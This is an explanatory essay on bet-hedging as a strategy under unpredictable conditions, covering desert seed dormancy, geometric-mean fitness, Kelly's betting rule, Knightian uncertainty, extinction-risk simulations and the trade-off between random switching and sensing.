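# Diversity and Randomness as Strategies for Robustness under Unpredictable Conditions

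## What does the argument claim?

Winter annuals of the Sonoran Desert, on the border of the United States and Mexico, sprout after rain, set seed and die within a single season. Between seasons they exist only as seeds in the soil. *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks*, from the University of Arizona's Desert Laboratory, notes that some of these seeds do not sprout even when conditions are favourable. *Dormancy and Germination in a Guild of Sonoran Desert Annuals* (2016) reports an experiment on eight such species under many combinations of temperature, rainfall and day length. Usually fewer than half the seeds germinated, and many living seeds did not sprout under any treatment.

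A seed that lies dormant through a wet year misses a chance to multiply. But if every seed sprouted at once, a single drought could kill the whole line. Ortiz-Ross (2025), in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments*, compares the dormant seeds to insurance against bad years. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means giving up some average success for less variation in success from one generation or period to the next. They use "strategy" to mean an inherited rule of development or behaviour, without supposing that the plant plans anything.

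The general claim is that a system facing unpredictable conditions may last longer with a mix of variants, some produced by chance, than with only the variant that does best on average. Gamblers, investors and engineers have versions of this idea.

### The argument in steps

1. Conditions change from one generation or period to the next, and no signal available beforehand shows which conditions are coming.
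2. Losses compound. Each generation grows from the survivors of the one before, so results multiply instead of adding up. As Yasui (2022), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered*, points out, one generation without survivors ends a line however well the other generations did.
3. The type that does best on average can therefore die out. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, give the case of a line adapted to wet years that perishes in a rare dry one.
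4. A mix of types keeps something alive, provided that the conditions fatal to one type spare another.
5. Chance is a cheap way to make the mix. If each seed has a fixed probability of staying dormant, a plant with many seeds gets roughly the right proportions without a weather forecast and without any mechanism for assigning roles among its seeds.

Diversity can arise without randomness, so one can accept the argument for diversity and still doubt the argument for randomness. The argument for diversity also has weak points. Where a reliable cue exists, Starrfelt and Kokko expect organisms to evolve plasticity, changing form or behaviour in response to the cue. Hedging may also not be worthwhile where a single type is unlikely to die out. In Yasui's computer simulations, lineages spread over three or more patches of land with independent conditions stopped going extinct even without hedging.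 With five patches, hedgers could still win only if hedging lowered their average success by about 3 per cent or less.

A mix also does little against a change that hurts every type. Ortiz-Ross describes models that William Cuello and colleagues built from 30 years of data on ten Sonoran plant species, to see how they would fare as rain becomes scarcer and less reliable. All the species declined in the models, and the drop in average rainfall hurt them more than the drop in reliability. Letting each species switch immediately to its ideal pattern of dormancy helped only slightly.

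### Diversity and randomness

Diversity means that several types are present at once, and randomness means that chance decides which type appears. Either can occur without the other, though the two are easy to confuse in desert seeds.

Yasui describes a mother who produces offspring suited to wet summers and offspring suited to dry summers in a fixed proportion. If she always lays six eggs of one type and four of the other, each clutch is diverse without any randomness. She could instead toss one coin and lay ten eggs of whichever type comes up, which would make the type random but every egg in the clutch the same. Biologists call picking a strategy at random from a fixed distribution "adaptive coin flipping", and Olofsson, Ripa and Jonzén (2009), in *Bet-hedging as an evolutionary game*, list it as a separate form of bet-hedging.

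Whether coin-tossing produces diversity depends on how many independent coins there are. If a thousand mothers each toss their own coin to choose a single type for their clutch, the population splits almost evenly between the two types, although every clutch is uniform. Yasui calls this "multi-lineage" bet-hedging, where each mother makes one type but different mothers make different types, and notes that it is as effective as mixing types within each clutch only when there are many mothers. With only three mothers, all three coins land the same way one time in four, which makes the population uniform. If every mother follows a single shared toss, the population is always uniform.

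### Two kinds of bet-hedging

Conservative bet-hedging produces one cautious type that does tolerably in all conditions, while diversified bet-hedging produces several types at once, so that some suit whatever conditions arrive. Starrfelt and Kokko match the first to the proverb about a bird in the hand and the second to the one about eggs in one basket. They illustrate both with an example from Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann (1987), in which annual plants grow where wet and dry years are equally likely. The table shows how many offspring one plant leaves, on a scale where 1 might stand for 100 seeds.

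| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| Generalist (conservative) | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed type (diversified) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

Each seed of the mixed type has a 44 per cent chance of growing into the dry-year form, regardless of the year. The wet-year specialist has the highest arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, and the generalist has the lowest. The geometric mean is the constant growth factor that would give the same end result as the varying factors multiplied together. Both hedgers have a higher geometric mean than both specialists. Because growth multiplies across generations, the type with the highest geometric mean takes over in the long run.

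Starrfelt and Kokko regard conservative and diversified hedging as ends of a single scale. Variance measures how widely results spread around their average. The variance of a type's overall success from year to year is roughly ρσ², where σ² is the variance in a single individual's success and ρ is the correlation in success between two individuals of that type in the same year. Conservative hedging lowers σ², which is zero for the generalist because every plant leaves 0.785 in every year. Diversified hedging lowers ρ. The figures in the table give a single plant a variance near 0.04 in both the mixed type and the wet-year specialist. But wet-year specialists all thrive or suffer together, so their ρ is 1, while the mixed type's is about 0.01. A strategy can also combine the two kinds of hedging.

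Biologists disagree about what should count as bet-hedging. On the usual definition, which Starrfelt and Kokko follow, a strategy qualifies only if it lowers the arithmetic mean as well as the variance. They apply this to a mother with two eggs, where each nest independently has a 50% chance of flooding. If she puts both eggs in one nest, either both survive or neither does. If she uses two nests, neither egg survives a quarter of the time, one survives half the time, and both survive a quarter of the time. Splitting the eggs reduces the variance but leaves the mean at one survivor, so on a strict reading it is not bet-hedging. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* defends the strict reading, arguing that if playing safe does not reduce an individual's expected success, it is the best choice and bet-hedging isn't needed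 to explain it.

In *What is bet-hedging, really?*, Ripa, Olofsson and Jonzén (2009) object that this definition poorly suits models in which success depends on how crowded the population is or how common each type is. Yasui's objection is more practical. Reviewers sometimes ask experimenters to show that a suspected hedger has both a lower arithmetic mean and a higher geometric mean than a comparison group. Yasui simulated competing lines in runs of ten generations, with a built-in disadvantage for hedging, and found no settings in which hedgers met both conditions in more than half the runs. Yasui would therefore count as bet-hedging any strategy that raises the geometric mean across generations, and so helps a line avoid extinction in an unpredictable environment, even if no disadvantage can be seen.

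That simulation is good evidence that ten generations are too few to reliably reveal a loss in average fitness, but it is no evidence that the loss is absent, since Yasui assumed one. The wider definition also covers a lot. Under it, a specialist spread over enough different patches becomes a bet-hedger of a kind, and Yasui expects bet-hedging to turn out to be a universal law of biology. *The foundations of bet hedging* (2024), in *Biology and Philosophy*, finds problems with both the orthodox definition and Yasui's, and proposes a richer classification of evolutionary responses to unpredictable variation. The strict definition does have one advantage for judging the general argument, because it keeps the average loss in view, and there would be little to argue about if a mix caused no such loss.

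### Known odds, unknown odds and the unimagined

The 44 per cent in the plant example is the best proportion only because half the years are dry. In many cases, nobody knows how frequent each condition is. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot.

People can know the odds by working them out from general principles, as with a die, or by counting past cases, as insurers do with fires. Knight contrasts these cases with that of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer forms an estimate, and may even estimate how far to trust it, but too few similar decisions exist to give a real frequency. Knight treats the differences between these cases as a matter of degree.

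When the odds are unknown, people can identify the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, defines Knightian uncertainty this way. For example, people might know that an action could lead to any of five bad outcomes but know almost nothing about how likely each one is. The economist John Kay places the coronavirus pandemic in this category. Many people expected a pandemic at some time, but Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

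Some outcomes can't be listed in advance because nobody has thought of them. Knight mentions these almost in passing, as "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that it would be odd to call them errors of judgement. Kay's example is the wheel, which no one could have imagined before its invention. The term "Knightian uncertainty" often covers unimagined outcomes as well as unknown odds, and *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) uses it mainly for unimagined outcomes.

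Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, writing "I do not believe it is valid" in a passage that Kay quotes. He held that economists could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. This position rested on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's argument that anyone whose choices do not fit a consistent set of probabilities will accept a series of attractive-looking bets that together guarantee a loss. Kay replies that sensible people decline most bets. In 1987 Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell went further than Friedman and argued that Knight himself had held the modern view, a claim Kay calls a rewriting of history.

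Knight's own text partly supports each side. He grants that a person facing a one-off decision turns the estimate into a probability and "feels" toward it as toward any other probability, but he denies that the number is based on a group of similar cases. Friedman's claim is about how people's choices can be described, and Knight's is about the basis for their probabilities, so both could be right.

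Someone who knows the odds can calculate the best proportions for a mix of variants, while someone who doesn't can still keep a mix but has to guess the proportions. If nobody has imagined an outcome, nobody can check in advance that even one member of the mix would survive it. Friedman's reply does not help here, because it covers only events that someone can conceive. Knight did think that pooling many cases helps somewhat even without known odds, since true uncertainties show "some tendency toward regularity" in groups, though this gives less assurance than an insurer can offer.

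### What "robust" can mean

People who call a system robust may mean that the whole survives, that each member does well, or that no member ever does great harm. The argument for a mix supports only the first claim, that the whole survives.

Yasui says that bet-hedging copes with inevitable failures rather than preventing them. If one breeding attempt yields ten offspring and another yields none, the average is five, and the line continues even though half its attempts failed. Engineers aim at something similar with what Kay calls modularity, which lets one part fail without endangering the rest. Both strategies protect the whole without protecting every part. Lehman and colleagues credit evolution as a whole with extraordinary robustness, even though it constantly discards lineages. They expect a single agent, however, to succeed in unforeseen situations or at least fail gracefully.

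Diversity can also increase the risk of harm to others. When a seedling dies in a drought, the plant loses only that seedling. In other systems, a member's failure can injure its neighbours or outsiders, so each new variant adds another chance of a dangerous one. If each of a hundred variants independently has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Such a collection could be almost certain to survive as a whole even though many of its members do badly and one does great harm.

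## Why can a mixed population outgrow the type that does best on average?

Growth multiplies from year to year, so variation slows it even when the average stays the same. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, compares two lines that both average 2.5 offspring per parent. One alternates between 2 and 3, the other between 1 and 4. After six generations, a founder of the steadier line has 216 descendants and a founder of the more variable line has 64, because the variable line loses more in its poor years than it gains in its good ones.

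Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If a population grows by the factors l₁, l₂, …, lₜ in successive years, the logarithm of its final size is the logarithm of its starting size plus log l₁ + log l₂ + … + log lₜ. If each year's weather is independent of earlier years, the average of the yearly terms approaches its expected value, E[log l], over time, just as the share of heads approaches a half over many coin tosses. This expected value is the long-run growth rate, and exponentiating it gives the geometric mean of the yearly factors.

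Stearns traces the use of the geometric mean for risky choices to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Bernoulli imagined a merchant in St Petersburg with goods worth 10,000 roubles coming by sea from Amsterdam, in a season when five ships in a hundred never arrive. Insurance costs 800 roubles, but the average loss is 500. Bernoulli compared the geometric mean of the merchant's total wealth with and without insurance, and found that the policy is worth buying for anyone who owns less than about 5,043 roubles apart from the cargo. Such a merchant does better to give up 300 roubles on average in exchange for certainty. Bernoulli also advised merchants to divide goods at risk into several portions.

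Bernoulli's argument concerned what money is worth to its owner. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, reached the same calculation without any assumption about the value of money, because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets". Kelly also described a case where the arithmetic mean is the right measure instead of the geometric mean. A gambler who may bet one dollar a week, and may not reinvest the winnings, should choose the bet with the highest expected return, because the weekly results add up instead of multiplying.

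### Two specialists and a mix

*Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited* (Philippi and Seger, 1989) uses a standard worked example of this argument to explain bet-hedging, and *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) uses the same example to question it. Types A and B are the dry-year and wet-year specialists from the earlier table. In dry years, which are the good years, A multiplies by 1.0 and B by 0.6. In wet years, which are the bad years, A multiplies by 0.58 and B by 1.0. A parent whose offspring are half A and half B multiplies by 0.8 in a good year and 0.79 in a bad one.

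The equal mix has an arithmetic mean of 0.795, slightly below B's 0.80, but its geometric mean is also 0.795, well above B's 0.775. After ten good years and ten bad years in any order, a million seeds become about 4,300 for A, 6,000 for B and 10,200 for the mix. The mix ends up about 1.7 times as large as B, although all three populations shrink.

This advantage depends on remaking the mix in every generation. If A and B each produced only their own form, a population that began with half a million seeds of each would have only about 5,200 left after the same twenty years, fewer than if all had been B. The remade mix does better because each surviving parent, whether A or B, produces both forms. Investors do the same when they restore their original proportions by selling some of what has risen and buying some of what has fallen.

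The mix outgrows B because its yearly factors vary less. If μ is the arithmetic mean of the yearly factors and σ² their variance, the geometric mean is roughly μ − σ²/2μ. B has a variance of 0.04, which takes 0.025 off its average of 0.80. The mix's average is 0.005 lower, at 0.795, but it keeps nearly all of that because it has almost no variance. Stearns cites a test on 233 series of stock values in which this and similar approximations all came within 1 per cent of the true figure.

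An equal split is close to the best mix. With a share b of type B, the population multiplies by 1 − 0.4b in a good year and by 0.58 + 0.42b in a bad one. Because the two kinds of year are equally likely, the best b maximizes the product of these factors. It is about 0.56, as in the mixed type of the earlier table. The geometric mean is 0.7954 at this share and 0.7950 at an equal split, so a plant with roughly the right proportions loses very little.

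Even in this simple setting, mixing is not always best. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) gives a general formula that yields the same 56 per cent when good and bad years are equally likely. By that formula, a mix is best only when good years make up between about 39 and 64 per cent of the total. Below that range, a pure population of B has the highest geometric mean, and above it, a pure population of A does.

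### The average outcome and the usual one

Okabe and Yoshimura (2022) point out in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* that multiplicative growth alone does not justify using the geometric mean. A population's average size over every possible sequence of weather grows at the arithmetic mean, and by that measure B stays ahead of the mix forever. After 1,000 years, B's average size is about 500 times that of the mix.

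Yet the mix is larger than B in 99.9 per cent of those possible histories. B's high average comes from the very few histories in which bad years, which suit B, greatly outnumber good ones. A line of plants lives through only one history, so its fate depends much more on what usually happens than on an average dominated by extremely rare sequences of weather.

Gambling has the same gap between the average result and the typical one. Levien, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Non-genetic variability*, describe a bet in which the gambler either doubles the stake or loses it. Suppose the chance of winning is 60 per cent. Someone who stakes everything on each of twenty bets has an expected fortune 38 times the original, but only about 1 chance in 27,000 of having any money left. Staking a fifth of current wealth each time gives the fastest long-run growth, about 2 per cent per bet.

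Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen brought this point into ecology in 1969. In *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments*, Keiding (1974) explains their result that a population in a varying environment is certain to go extinct eventually if the expected logarithm of the number of offspring is below zero, even if the expected number of offspring is above one. Levien and colleagues compare the logarithm of population size to a random walk with a drift. Good and bad years push it up and down, but the average logarithm of the number of offspring determines its long-term direction.

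### Kelly's rule

The best proportions take a simple form when a mismatch is fatal, so that each condition spares only the type suited to it. Let condition i have probability pᵢ, let type i make up a share fᵢ of the offspring, and let each member of that type leave oᵢ offspring when its condition arrives. The whole population then multiplies by fᵢoᵢ, and its long-run growth rate is

Σ pᵢ log(fᵢoᵢ) = Σ pᵢ log oᵢ + Σ pᵢ log fᵢ.

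The payoffs oᵢ appear only in Σ pᵢ log oᵢ, which doesn't depend on the shares, so the best shares depend only on the probabilities. Moving a tiny share ε from type j to type i changes the growth rate by ε(pᵢ/fᵢ − pⱼ/fⱼ). At the best mix no such move can help, so pᵢ/fᵢ must be equal for all types. Since the probabilities and the shares each add up to 1, each fᵢ must equal pᵢ.

If one year in four is dry, a quarter of the offspring should be of the dry-year type, even if that type leaves a hundred times as many offspring in dry years as the other type does in wet ones. Leaving more offspring in dry years multiplies the number of survivors by the same factor whatever the type's share of the population, so it is no reason to increase that share. In Kelly's horse-racing version of the problem, where the track takes no cut, the gambler divides the whole bankroll among the horses in proportion to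 their chances of winning and "ignores the posted odds".

Kelly's rule fails when each type does worse in the wrong years but still contributes something, because the best mix then depends on the payoffs too. In Philippi and Seger's example, if 60 per cent of years were good, the best mix would be about 83 per cent type A, whereas Kelly's rule would give 60 per cent.

Kelly showed that when a racetrack takes a cut of the bets, the best plan may be to keep some money back. The plan can also include bets that lose money on average, because they pay out when the others fail. Similarly, a type that could not sustain itself alone may still belong in the best mix.

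### What wrong odds cost

Kelly's rule requires someone to know the probabilities. If the true ones are pᵢ but the shares follow mistaken estimates fᵢ, the growth rate falls below its best possible value by

D(p‖f) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/fᵢ).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the estimates are exactly right and positive otherwise. Suppose two conditions are equally likely, but a line produces 80 per cent of one type and 20 per cent of the other. The divergence is 0.223 (in natural logarithms), which reduces the long-run growth factor by a fifth. After ten years of each condition, the line would be about 1/87 as large as one that produced the two types equally.

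Misjudging the probability of a rare condition is especially harmful. Fleig and Balasubramanian (2023), in *Playing it safe*, show that the divergence becomes very sensitive to error when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. For example, a mix based on an estimate of 45 per cent when the true probability is 50 per cent loses about 0.5 per cent of its growth factor. A mix based on an estimate of 1 per cent when the true probability is 6 per cent loses nearly 6 per cent, although both estimates are off by five percentage points. If the mix leaves out the type that can survive the rare condition, the divergence is infinite, because the whole population dies the first time that condition occurs.

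When data are scarce, Fleig and Balasubramanian recommend shifting the estimate from the observed frequencies towards a less extreme default, then relying more on the observations as they accumulate. In their model of bacteria that switch randomly between types, this increased population growth. The advice is useful when someone can list the possible conditions but has only poor estimates of how often each occurs.

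A bookmaker's odds imply probabilities, so a horse that returns four dollars for every dollar bet has an implied chance of one in four. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) expresses Kelly's growth rate, when the bookmaker takes no cut, as the divergence of the bookmaker's probabilities from the true ones minus the divergence of the gambler's. The gambler's money therefore grows even if his estimates are imperfect, as long as the bookmaker's are worse.

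### Cohen's seed bank

A dormant seed resembles money that a gambler keeps back. In 1966 Cohen modelled an annual plant whose seeds can sprout or wait in the soil, and in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* derived the fraction that should sprout for the fastest long-run growth. Each year's stock of seeds consists of the dormant seeds that have survived and the new seeds that the sprouted ones have produced. The long-run growth rate is

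r = E[log(gK + (1 − g)s)].

Here g is the fraction of seeds that germinate, K is the number of new seeds that each germinated seed yields, and s is the chance that a dormant seed survives until the next year. K varies with the weather, and E is the average over all kinds of year, weighted by probability.

Suppose that half the years are good, and that a seed that sprouts produces five new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. Dormant seeds have an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year. If every seed sprouts, the stock multiplies by 2.5 on average but disappears in the first bad year. If no seed ever sprouts, the stock shrinks by a fifth every year. The stock grows fastest in the long run if about 40 per cent of the seeds sprout each year. It then multiplies by 2.5 in good years and 0.48 in bad ones. The geometric mean of these two factors is 1.09, so the stock grows by about 9 per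 cent a year in the long run.

In general, if good years have probability P and yield Y seeds per sprout, and bad years yield none, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is (PY − s)/(Y − s), provided this is above zero. As Y becomes large, the fraction approaches P, which is Kelly's rule again. If even the worst year yields more than s new seeds per sprout, dormancy is wasteful and every seed should germinate.

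Biologists have tested predictions from Cohen's model on desert annuals, but the model is incomplete. Etheridge and de Oliveira Madeira (2026), in *How seed banks evolve in plants*, note that it gives every dormant seed the same chance of sprouting each year, while real seeds usually follow more complicated schedules. Cohen also assumed that the seed bank was already established, so the model does not show whether a rare mutant with dormant seeds could spread among plants without them, or how chance would affect the outcome in a finite population.

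### How long is the long run?

Kelly proved that in an endless game, a gambler who maximises the average logarithm of their wealth will eventually get ahead of any rival who divides their money in some other fixed way, and will stay ahead. According to Tal and Tran, Leo Breiman extended this result in 1961 to rivals who change their bets as they go. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best plan depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke.

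A mixed population can take a long time to pull ahead. In Philippi and Seger's example, the equal mix's chance of being larger than B is about 59 per cent after 20 years, 82 per cent after a century and 99.9 per cent after a millennium. Stearns warns that where disasters are rare and fitness otherwise varies little, a risk-prone type may outcompete a cautious one for hundreds or even thousands of generations.

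Tal and Tran partly defend the use of the geometric mean over short periods. They treat two lineages as opponents in a game. A lineage wins if it is the larger after a set number of generations and has never fallen below an extinction threshold. The lineages start at random sizes with the same average, so that a strategy cannot win most of the time by only a tiny margin. When both lineages use the mix with the highest geometric mean, neither can improve its chances by switching to another mix, however many generations the game lasts.

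Despite that result, the mix most likely to win against a lineage with some other fixed strategy varies with the opponent and the length of the game. In Tal and Tran's simulations, the result held when extinction was unlikely. With higher extinction thresholds, the stable solution sometimes moved to a different mix, split into several or disappeared.

### Does a higher geometric mean prevent extinction?

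A line can have good long-run prospects and still die out early. Okabe and Yoshimura calculate the chance that a population will be below some small size after many years. After t years, the logarithm of its size has changed by tμ on average, with a spread of about σ√t, where μ now stands for the mean of the logarithm of the yearly factor and σ for its standard deviation. Over long periods, the chance of ending below that small size therefore depends on the ratio μ/σ, while the geometric mean depends only on μ.

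For a growing population, maximising the ratio μ/σ usually means taking less risk than maximising the geometric mean. Okabe and Yoshimura apply the ratio to cabbage butterflies that can lay eggs in two habitats. In the rich habitat the eggs multiply by 5 in two years out of three, but grazing animals destroy nearly all of them in the third. In the poor habitat they always multiply by 0.7. The geometric mean is highest with 62 per cent of the eggs in the rich habitat, and μ/σ is highest with 41 per cent. Laying 41 per cent there instead of 62 lowers the long-run growth factor from about 1.45 to 1.36.

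The ratio is not a complete guide to success either. Okabe and Yoshimura find that a gambler who follows the ratio would not take the bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning at all, and so would avoid bankruptcy but never make any money. Someone who cares about both growth and survival has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito tested the geometric mean on simulated populations made up of whole individuals. This allowed a population to die out, as real ones do, when its last member left no offspring. Repeatedly multiplying a population's size by 0.8 would never quite bring it to zero. The runs discussed here began with 100 individuals. In each generation, the computer first drew the conditions, which set the average number of offspring, and then drew a whole number of offspring for each individual.

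They used two models for the second draw. In Model 1 the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, so an individual is less likely to leave none when the average is high. In Model 2 each individual leaves 0, 1 or 2 offspring, and the chance of leaving none is always 30 per cent. Model 2 separates the risk of dwindling to a single individual from the risk that that individual fails to reproduce.

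With the arithmetic mean fixed at 1.005, survival fell as the geometric mean fell in both models, as the classical argument predicts. But when Okabe and colleagues fixed the geometric mean at 0.95 and varied the other settings, survival after 100 generations was higher when the yearly factors were more variable.

Okabe and colleagues found the same effect in a simpler comparison of three pairs of equally likely yearly growth factors: 0.8 and 0.75, 0.6 and 1.0, and 0.5 and 1.2. Each pair has a geometric mean of 0.775. After about 15 generations, populations with the most variable pair had the highest survival rate. But the more variable pairs also have higher arithmetic means (0.775, 0.80 and 0.85), as they must when the geometric mean is fixed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variability.

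The most direct challenge comes from Philippi and Seger's own example, which Okabe and colleagues ran a million times in Model 1. The equal mix had the highest survival rate for about the first 30 generations, but B had overtaken it after about 40. The mix shrinks by about a fifth every year, in good and bad years alike. B neither grows nor shrinks on average in a bad year, so a chance run of bad years can keep a few of its populations alive for longer.

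Okabe and colleagues conclude that the example does not support a long-term advantage for bet-hedging, though they call the differences extremely small. The reversal also occurs among very few survivors. By generation 40, the expected size of a B population that began with 100 individuals is about 0.013, so at most about 1.3 per cent of the runs can still have survivors. Nearly all the populations that died out in the simulation did so before B gained its advantage.

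When a line is shrinking (μ is negative), more variation brings μ/σ closer to zero and gives the line a better chance of lasting longer before it dies out. When the line is growing, more variation lowers the ratio and raises the risk of extinction. If every factor in Philippi and Seger's example were 30 per cent higher, the equal mix would grow by about 4 per cent in good years and 3 per cent in bad ones, while B would shrink by 22 per cent in good years and grow by 30 per cent in bad ones. Both would have a geometric mean above 1, but only B would be at risk from an unlucky run of weather.

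The classical argument therefore holds for relative size. In a large population and over enough time, the mix with the higher geometric mean almost certainly ends up larger. The argument needs more qualification when applied to survival. Okabe and colleagues also simulated a line that could divide its offspring between a risky habitat and a safe, slightly declining one. Dividing them did improve survival in that case, but the best division depended on how many generations they measured.

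Small population size also affects which type takes over. *Beyond the (geometric) mean* (Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich, 2024) describes the classical view that bet-hedging should evolve if and only if the hedger has a higher geometric mean fitness than its rival. Okabe and colleagues cite the work of Weissman and colleagues on finite populations as evidence that a higher geometric mean is not enough. When the geometric means differed by about 0.01, the relative chances of takeover reversed at a population size of around 100.

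Etheridge and de Oliveira Madeira studied whether a mutant with a seed bank would take over a plant population. The mutant makes as many seeds as its rivals but delays germination in some of them. In a population of constant or growing size, with steady seed production, it was less likely to take over than a mutation with no effect. In a slowly declining population it was more likely to, since some of its seeds date from a time when there were more plants. Short-term swings in seed production could also favour it, even when the number of plants was constant, but only for some patterns of germination.

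## When is guessing at random better than sensing and responding?

A hedging population always has some members of the wrong type, and their losses slow its growth. It would avoid those losses if every member changed to suit each new set of conditions. Organisms can come close to this through plasticity or adaptive tracking, so random variation is worth these losses only where both work badly.

*Transgenerational Plasticity and Bet-Hedging* (2020) gives examples of plasticity. Some *Daphnia*, small freshwater crustaceans, grow protective forms if they sense chemicals from predators while developing. Crowded aphids produce winged offspring that can leave the colony. Plasticity needs a cue that predicts the coming conditions and arrives early enough to act on. Law and Xue (2023) point out in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* that organisms must also spend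 resources building and running the machinery for sensing, and that conditions may have changed again by the time a new trait has developed.

In adaptive tracking, selection changes the population without any individual having to adjust. Types that suit the new conditions leave more offspring and become more common. Selection needs no sensor, but it needs inherited differences to act on, and the population has to survive while poorly adapted. The shift takes several generations, so the population lags behind its environment. If conditions reverse every generation or two, the population keeps adapting to conditions that have just ended.

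### Switching at random or on a signal

A simple model shows when random variation beats sensing. In the model, a large population of genetically identical cells lives in an environment that alternates between two states at irregular times, with each state lasting τ hours on average. There are two types of cell, one suited to each state. The suited type multiplies at rate f and the other at the lower rate f − Δ. Daughter cells inherit their mother's type, but any cell can switch type.

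Suppose first that the cells sense the environment. The sensor lowers every cell's growth rate by c, all the time. After a change, mismatched cells switch to the right type at rate H. The long-run growth rate is

Λ(sensing) = f − c − (1/τ) log(1 + Δ/H).

The last term is the cost of delay, which the population pays once per change while its cells are still switching.

Now suppose that the cells have no sensor and switch at a low rate h in either direction, whatever the environment. If each state lasts long enough for the population to settle, the growth rate is roughly

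Λ(random) = f − h − (1/τ) log(1 + Δ/2h).

Random switching needs no sensor, but it lowers the growth rate by h because cells constantly switch from the better type to the worse one. The delay after the environment changes is also longer, because the newly favoured type starts at only about h/Δ of the population and has to multiply from there.

Faster switching wastes more cells but shortens the delay. Raising h by a small amount lowers growth by that amount through wasted cells and raises it by about 1/(τh) times that amount through the shorter delay. These effects balance at h = 1/τ, so cells should switch about as often as the environment does. With more than two states, the best rate of switching from type j to type i is bᵢⱼ/τⱼ, where τⱼ is the average duration of state j and bᵢⱼ is the chance that state i comes next. The best switching rates therefore match the statistics of the environment,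 much as the shares bet under Kelly's rule match the probabilities of the outcomes.

Suppose the right type grows at a rate of 1 per hour, the wrong type shrinks at the same rate (so Δ = 2), and sensing cells switch at a rate of 2 per hour after a change. The sensor reduces the growth rate by 0.02 per hour.

| Average time between changes | Growth rate, random switching | Growth rate, sensing | Highest sensor cost worth paying |
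|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.049 |
| 300 hours | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.007 |

Random switching does better than sensing when changes are more than about 300 hours apart, because the sensor causes a loss every hour, whether or not anything changes. Its total loss between changes rises from 2 to 20 as the interval grows from 100 hours to 1,000. The total loss from random switching rises only from 5.6 to 7.9, because it depends on the logarithm of the interval.

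A more erratic environment strengthens the case for sensing. If there were eight states instead of two, and each of the other seven was equally likely to come next, random switchers would have to divide their switching among seven types, so each type would be rarer when the environment came to favor it. At 100 hours between changes, the largest burden a sensor could impose and still be worthwhile would rise from 0.049 to about 0.069, if one sensor could detect all eight states.

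Random switchers can evolve suitable switching rates without sensing anything, because lineages with better rates outgrow the others. Switching too often slows growth more than switching too seldom. When the environment changes every 100 hours, cells that switch at ten times the best rate lose about 0.067 in growth rate, while cells that switch at a tenth of the best rate lose about 0.014. The smaller loss applies only to a large population, because at that low switching rate about one cell in 2,000 is of the reserve type, and a population of a few hundred would often have none when the environment changed.

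### What a cue is worth

Unlike the cells' sensor, most cues are sometimes wrong. In *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, Rivoire and Leibler (2010) calculate how much such a cue can add to growth. They begin with the case behind Kelly's rule, where only the type that matches the environment survives, and assume every member of the population receives the same cue.

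Without a cue, the best mix grows more slowly than a population that always knew what was coming. The difference in growth rate is the entropy of the environment, a measure of how uncertain its state is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of condition x. After a cue Y arrives, some uncertainty usually remains. Its average amount is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), which comes from the same formula with the probabilities revised in the light of the cue. The reduction in uncertainty,

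I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

is the mutual information between the cue and the environment. It is zero if the cue is unrelated to the conditions. In this simplest model, the cue raises the best possible growth rate by exactly I(X;Y).

Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely, and that each plant of the right type leaves three offspring while the wrong type leaves none. With no cue, a population split equally between the two types grows by a factor of 1.5 every year. A perfect cue would double that factor to 3. A cue that is right 80 per cent of the time has a mutual information of 0.193 (in natural logarithms) with the type of year, which raises the long-run growth factor by 21 per cent, to about 1.82.

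To achieve this, the plant must follow the cue only partly. If all its offspring matched the forecast, the first wrong forecast would kill the whole line. The plant does best by applying Kelly's rule to the revised probabilities, making 80 per cent of its offspring the forecast type and 20 per cent the other. If it made 99 per cent the forecast type, its growth factor would be about 1.19, lower than if it had ignored the cue.

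If the wrong type can also leave some offspring, mutual information is only an upper limit on how much a cue can raise growth. In Philippi and Seger's example of dry-year and wet-year specialists, the same 80 per cent cue would raise the growth factor by about 13 per cent instead of 21. The best response would be to make every offspring the forecast type, since a mistake would reduce the population by less than half. An unreliable cue therefore justifies a mix of types only when mistakes do enough harm.

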